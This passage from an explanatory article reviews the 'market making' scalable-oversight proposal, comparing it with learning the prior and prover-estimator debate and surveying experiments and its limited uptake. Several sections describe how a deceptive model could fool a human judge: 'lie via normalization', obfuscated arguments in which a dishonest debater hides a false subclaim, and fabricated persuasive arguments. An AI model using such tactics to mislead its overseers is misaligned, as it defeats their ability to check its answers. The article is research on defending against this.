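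Market making also has a stated target, but it is much harder to reason about than HCH. Taken literally, "every relevant argument" could include texts that exploit quirks of human psychology, and nobody knows what a person would believe after reading those. In HCH, people write all the messages, whereas a market-making judge reads text from a model trained to be as persuasive as possible.

### The predictor as a learned prior

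Irving has pointed to a connection between market making and another of Christiano's ideas, *Learning the prior* (2020), which is about how to make a model generalise to new kinds of questions as a thoughtful person would. For example, a model trained to recognise huskies from photos that mostly show them in snow might learn that a white lower half means "husky", and then fail on summer photos. A person would find that rule implausible from the start.

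Christiano's remedy is to express what the data teach as a text, Z, that people can use. Developers search for the Z with the highest score:

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is the probability a person gives Z before seeing the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability they would give to the correct label y for a photo x if they assumed Z was true. The sum runs over all the training photos.

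Suppose one candidate for Z is that huskies look like wolves. It has a prior of 0.01 and leads people to give each correct label a probability of 0.90. The snow rule has a prior of one in a million but raises that probability to 0.95. With 100 photos, the wolf description scores −15.1 and the snow rule −18.9, so the wolf description wins despite fitting the photos less well. Beyond about 170 photos, the snow rule would win, because a prior can outweigh only a limited amount of evidence.

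A second model then learns to imitate people who use the winning Z on a sample of the new photos. People use their judgement to generalize from winter to summer, and the neural network only has to fill in between examples of the same kind. For difficult subjects, Z might be as large as a library, which nobody could read in full, so Christiano suggests having debaters quote the relevant parts.

Hubinger's closing remarks in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), which Irving mostly wrote, compare the market in market making to Z. The predictor implicitly holds a vast collection of answers, and the adversary quotes a few of them at a time. Training then pushes those answers to agree with one another.

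Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen to show why a model's answers to different questions should agree. Suppose economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. A model might recommend both policies in separate conversations. A debate about stimulus wouldn't expose the conflict if the minimum wage never came up. In market making, the adversary can quote the predictor's answer on the minimum wage to move its forecast on stimulus. Hubinger proposes a similar rule for debate that would let a debater point out that its opponent would have answered another question inconsistently.

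This works only if the adversary can show the inconsistency to a person. Irving worries about a strategy he calls "lie via normalization", in which each probability looks reasonable but their sum is too high. Suppose the tenant will move out on exactly one of the next 1,000 days, and the predictor gives each day a probability of 0.2%. The total is 200%, but a judge who sees ten of these answers will notice nothing wrong.

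Broader questions could expose the error. If the predictor correctly says that the tenant is certain to leave within the 1,000 days, then for some span of days its answer must differ from the sum of its answers for the two halves. The adversary can quote those three answers, and the judge can check them. But many beliefs don't divide this neatly. Irving discusses an assumption that would help: people can work out the probability of everything in Z from the probabilities of small groups of statements. Hubinger says market making relies on a very similar assumption, that a short summary can always convey what the predictor believes.

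*Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that checking Z as a whole is harder than using it. A person may need only a small part of Z to make one prediction, but has to consider all of it to assess how plausible it is. The same probably applies to market making, where a judge could make good use of a few quoted answers without being able to tell whether the predictor's answers are consistent overall.

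### Prover-estimator debate

A newer form of debate also has one model that assigns probabilities. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes it as a response to obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters can know that there is an error somewhere but neither can find it.

Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. In an ordinary debate, the opponent has to pick the false one, then do the same with ten smaller ranges, and so on for about 300 rounds. An opponent who can only guess has one chance in 10³⁰⁰ of getting every round right.

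In the new protocol, the prover answers the question and splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

The estimator can now assign 0% to "the number is prime" and 90% to each of the ten subclaims. These probabilities are consistent because exactly one range contains a factor and the estimator hasn't identified which. If the prover bets that one of the estimates is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so the estimator loses nothing on average, even without finding the factor.

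The prover's reward is closer to a real trader's profit than the adversary's reward in market making is. If the estimate is p and the claim later turns out to be worth v, the prover earns v − p for saying "too low" and p − v for saying "too high", which is the profit on one share traded at the estimator's price. This amount is multiplied by a weight that grows each round. The value v comes from the estimator's probabilities for the next set of subclaims, or from the person in the last round. A prover that bets in the wrong direction loses, whereas the adversary in market making gains from moving the forecast in either direction.

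The estimator in prover-estimator debate gives the probability that a claim is true, while the predictor in market making forecasts what a judge will finally believe. A person in prover-estimator debate judges only the last small claim and never has to work out an answer from a whole transcript. Developers using that method keep the prover, which produces arguments, whereas in market making they keep the predictor and discard the model that produces arguments.

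The new protocol is also zero-sum and comes with a theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed an error in how an earlier version of the theorem defined stability. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* considers an honest prover that knows the answer to every subclaim and whose argument has a sensitivity of at most ρ. Sensitivity is roughly how much a small error in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. With d levels of splitting, this prover can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, which is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and d = 3. A competent estimator can limit any prover's payoff to this amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small allowance for error. Developers can therefore tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has worked. In market making, a forecast looks the same whether it has settled on the truth or a falsehood.

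The guarantee requires a lot of computation when a claim has many parts. The proved limit on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but more than a billion for the ten in the example. The protocol also rejects true answers supported only by sensitive arguments, so it can be unhelpful even when it doesn't reward a lie.

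Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, commented on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. She praised the technical work but didn't think it should change people's views much on whether such arguments are a problem. She noted that a judge could always stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is telling honest complicated arguments from dishonest ones, and she didn't think the protocol did this for her original examples.

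Irving added that the two debaters need similar knowledge and ability, since a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against. The protocol still depends on the person in the last round. Another commenter asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable. The prover chooses the subclaims, so it could force the estimator to either contradict the person or give inconsistent probabilities, and the estimator would lose either way. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue, and said that some protocols might withstand certain kinds.

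## What has been built, and why little work followed

The claims about market making in these comparisons are still theoretical, because nobody seems to have published a predictor trained this way. Hubinger called for experiments when he proposed the scheme in June 2020. The two implementations since then prompt existing language models to play the roles, without training them.

### A notebook without the training step

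The earlier implementation, *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024), was a project for a course on AI alignment and won the course's prize for scalable oversight. It came out on 19 June 2024, almost four years after the proposal. The project is a notebook that combines explanation with runnable code, and its agents are open-weight language models, which anyone can download.

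Holmes calls it a toy implementation. It omits reinforcement learning and backpropagation, the steps that would use the two losses to change the models. In the lease example, a predictor without these steps would start at 0.30 however many similar leases it had seen. Holmes says the work does not evaluate whether the proposal is effective. The work shows that open models can act as agents in the scheme, so a researcher could add the training without a laboratory's private models.

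### Models trading on answers

Gho and colleagues ran a much larger test in November 2025. In each run, one model played two parts. As the market maker, it gave a claim, its reasons and a number between 0 and 1. As the trader, it read these and wrote one sentence meant to move the number as far as possible. The market maker then answered again, with access to the trader's earlier arguments. Their stopping rule allowed two to nine arguments per run. The paper doesn't report the typical number.

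The sample prompt shows that this set-up can leave the trader with only an implausible position to argue. The question is whether someone did wrong by using dishwashing liquid to clean the dishes. The market maker outputs 0.0, which means certainty that this was acceptable. The number can only go up, so the trader can move it only by arguing that washing the dishes was immoral. The prompt includes an instruction not to make up information, which presumably prevents the worst arguments. Hubinger's adversary would have no such instruction and would be deterred from making things up only by the risk that a later argument would expose the fabrication.

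The researchers tested sixteen models: five from OpenAI, seven sizes of Qwen3 and four of Llama 3. The questions came from four benchmarks. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, Scruples has everyday dilemmas from online advice forums, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests general knowledge and reasoning. The fourth, ETHICS, supplied one set of questions on basic moral intuitions and another on justice. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the market maker's first prediction (the baseline) to its last.

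| Models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, intuitions | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (5) | 2.74 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.77 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3 (7) | 6.08 | 6.05 | 6.67 | 6.05 | 9.99 |
| Llama 3 (4) | 5.00 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 0.66 | −0.86 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 10% is the average for the Qwen3 models on the justice questions. Across the 80 combinations of sixteen models and five question sets, accuracy rose in 58 and fell in 22. Without Qwen3, it rose in 25 and fell in 20, which is not much better than chance. Most of the average Llama gain on TruthfulQA comes from the largest model, which gained 17 points while the other three gained an average of one point.

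Mid-sized models often gained the most. Averaged over the five question sets, the smallest Qwen3 model gained almost nothing, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 14 points and the largest gained 6.5. Gho and colleagues suggest that very small models can't use the arguments, while large ones start out more accurate and have less room to improve. The pattern isn't encouraging for a method meant to supervise very capable models, although harder questions would leave the large models more room.

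The paper also reports that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but it gives no table of debate results and doesn't describe how the debates worked. Its conclusion adds that debate produced larger relative gains in some configurations. This evidence is too limited to rank the two methods.

### What the trading experiments measured

The number in these runs was the model's own estimate of the right answer, because there was no separate judge whose belief it could forecast. The market maker was in effect both predictor and judge, and the researchers scored it against the benchmark's answer key. They kept the repeated forecasts, the arguments meant to move them and a test for convergence, but left out the judge's final answer, both losses, cross-examination and oversight. Per-step myopia wasn't really present either, since the trader never received a reward and so had no future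 reward to ignore.

The measure of success also differs from what Hubinger's scheme would need. Only the predictor's first forecast counts at deployment, and if training had worked, the gain in the table would be zero. A large gain shows that arguments improve an untrained model's answers, which is a useful starting point because the predictor would otherwise have nothing worth learning to anticipate. It doesn't show that a predictor can learn to anticipate the arguments.

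We also can't learn much from these gains about whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger model. The trader was the same model as the market maker, so neither had knowledge or ability that the other lacked. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith on both sides and didn't test deceptive traders.

A later experiment by largely the same group, reported in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), offers some evidence that the gains did not come from giving the model several tries at the question. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model revised its own answers over three rounds, its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 76.4% to 67.2%. This evidence is limited, because a Llama model of the same size had lost 0.6 points on TruthfulQA in the trading experiments, and nobody has run the same check on the Qwen3 models,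 which gained the most.

### Markets without a judge in 2026

The trading experiments used a different kind of market from the 2026 paper, although seven of the eight researchers behind them also worked on that paper. Copies of the Llama model each started with $100 and bought shares in one of two possible answers to a TruthfulQA question, while a formula set the prices. The copies didn't argue, and the answer key decided which shares paid out. Such a market can't be used to supervise a model on questions that have no answer key.

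Adding traders didn't help. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were right between 66.0% and 69.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone. The copies tended to get the same questions wrong. If ρ is the correlation between two copies' errors, then N copies are worth this many independent forecasters:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.70, so ten copies are equivalent to 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent ones. The formula cannot exceed 1/ρ, so a thousand copies would also be equivalent to about 1.4. Much of the correlation came from preference optimization, which, like RLHF, trains models to produce the answers people prefer. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Between models from different families, the correlation was only 0.40.

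Shared errors could be a problem for market making. If developers make the predictor and the adversary from the same language model, the adversary may miss the predictor's mistakes, and the forecast will settle because the adversary hasn't found the argument that would change it. Begin and colleagues measured shared errors in answers, not in the search for arguments, so this is only a plausible extension of their result. Using two different model families might reduce the risk.

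They also compared their market with a form of debate in which ten models read one another's answers and then answer again. With nine honest models and one told to oppose the truth, debate was right 74.0% of the time and the market 67.6%. With one honest model and nine hostile ones, debate fell to 44.0% and the market to 59.6%. Reading one another's answers seems to help when most models are honest and to spread errors when most aren't. Neither method puts arguments before a judge, so this result can't be used to compare Hubinger's scheme with Irving's.

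Some economists and computer scientists are approaching a similar problem differently. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which traders submit evidence as well as bets, and the evidence can decide the outcome. In the main example, traders bet on which of two AI models is better at some task, and each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. Suppose the market closes after 100 test questions, and model A got 60 right and model B got 50. The market then picks a winner at random, with odds that favour the higher score. A setting controls how much the lead counts, and with one choice of that setting, A would have an 88% chance of winning.

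Hossain and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, traders can gain at most a small amount by misreporting their beliefs or withholding evidence. Market making instead relies on a judge to decide what the evidence shows, which is necessary for something like a lease, where clauses for and against cannot be counted. Hossain and colleagues' review of related work covers self-resolving markets and several other ways of eliciting honest reports, but not Hubinger's proposal.

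Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's scoring rule is the most direct theoretical successor. They also built a working server for trading information but report no experiment on oversight.

### A thin paper trail

Researchers have mentioned market making fairly often since 2020 but have done little work on it. The AI Alignment Forum, where Hubinger posted the idea, has a topic page called *Market making (AI safety technique)*, but it is a stub that lists three posts. One is the proposal, which has 40 comments. The other two, a post about the potential of interpretability research and *Learning the smooth prior*, are from 2022 and have no comments.

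Hubinger finished his overview of eleven safety proposals in May 2020, a month before he posted market making. The version he released in December covers debate and several forms of amplification but not market making, so readers who used the overview as a guide to the field would not have learned of market making from it.

The clearest call for experiments from anyone else came from Bowman and colleagues, who wrote in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) that they were "eager to see empirical trials" of debate, market making and recursive reward modelling. Their own experiment used a simpler method, in which people answered hard questions with the help of a chatbot.

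Later mentions are mostly brief. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* gives the scheme a short section and calls it a variant of debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) lists it in its references, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) includes it in a list of proposed methods, alongside debate and self-critique. Gho and colleagues, who wrote one of the few papers to try the idea, cite Hubinger's post but wrongly credit it to Cameron Holmes.

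Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) came close to testing market making in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. With funding from Anthropic, they released software that compares oversight methods and lets anyone add a new one. They list market making among the existing proposals, but their experiments covered debate, consultancy and two simpler baselines. Adding market making would take some adaptation, because the software scores an agent that argues for an assigned answer, while Hubinger's adversary may argue for either side.

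### How debate pulled ahead

The 2018 proposal for debate included an experiment in which two debaters revealed parts of an image to help a limited judge classify it. The benchmark paper lists five more experimental studies of debate, dated between November 2023 and September 2024. One was a progress update from Anthropic. Another trained models to win debates by arguing against themselves, which nobody has done for market making. Shah, the main critic of market making, co-wrote a third.

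The results were encouraging but uneven. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three of the studies, which used human and model judges. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, provided the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. That condition rather favours debate, since a judge who hears both sides ought to do better than one who hears only the wrong side in half the cases. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, conclude from the earlier studies that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

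Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues wanted a fairer comparison, so they measured how much better an agent does when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. They used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as the agents. On a scale with a maximum of 2, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and the judge alone scored 1.24. Debate raised the average probability the judge gave to the right answer from about 81% to about 85%. Consultancy scored no more than 0.37, much worse than the judge alone.

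*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) reports a larger experiment. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, with or without a critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic could agree or disagree. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which is the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones.

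| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes were not statistically significant. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judge also tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

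Their result has some bearing on market making, although they mention the method only as related work. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. A judge who sees an answer and then one independent critique is in much the same position as a judge after the first round of market making. If the pattern holds for market making too, the adversary needs to be better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge needs to check the adversary's claims. The trading experiments of 2025 used one model for both roles, so they couldn't test whether a more capable adversary would help.

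### Why few people took it up

Nobody seems to have published a reason for dropping market making. The closest thing to one is Shah's 2020 criticism about convergence and competitiveness. Whether it put other researchers off can only be inferred.

The convergence objection may have discouraged some researchers, since few people want to spend months training two models that might never converge. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a clear failure on Shah's coin example would itself have been worth publishing. Debate also had a serious known problem, obfuscated arguments, and researchers responded by designing new versions of debate.

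Market making also lost its main theoretical distinction less than four weeks after Hubinger proposed it, when he published the proof that amplification reaches EXP too. Anyone interested in market making for its theoretical power could now get the same power from amplification while training only one model.

Market making also differs from debate in its per-step myopia, but this was hard to use without a reliable way to check for it. An experiment without such a check could have measured whether the predictor's answers were good, but it couldn't have shown that market making is safer than debate.

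The cost of human judgment explains only part of why little work followed. If a judge reads ten 100-word arguments per question at 250 words a minute, each question takes four minutes, and 10,000 training questions would take 667 hours of reading alone. That is far too much for a course project, but a large laboratory could afford it. Debate also needs human verdicts, and researchers have often avoided the expense by using a weaker model as the judge. They could do the same for market making.

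A more important difference may be how easily people can start testing each scheme. Researchers can learn something about debate by prompting two existing models to argue and checking whether the judge becomes more accurate. Most of the debate experiments did this, and it is within a small team's resources. The central claim of market making is that a predictor will learn to give the judge's considered answer before anyone argues. Prompting alone cannot test this claim, because the predictor has to be trained on many final judgments while the adversary keeps changing. Both implementations so far stopped before that training.

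Institutional backing then extended debate's lead. Anthropic worked on debate, and Google DeepMind made it central to its oversight plans in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper cites debate's theoretical properties as grounds for optimism and recommends realistic experiments on debate with both people and language models. It compares debate with weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels, but not with market making, so it doesn't reject Hubinger's scheme.

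Each study of debate also made the next one easier, since researchers could reuse its questions, baselines and measures of success. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that these experiments don't generalise to other oversight methods, so they built a benchmark that could. Before that benchmark existed, anyone who wanted to compare market making with debate would have had to design a fair comparison as well as train the models. If they saw market making as just a variant of debate, as the 2023 survey described it, they had little reason to do that extra work.
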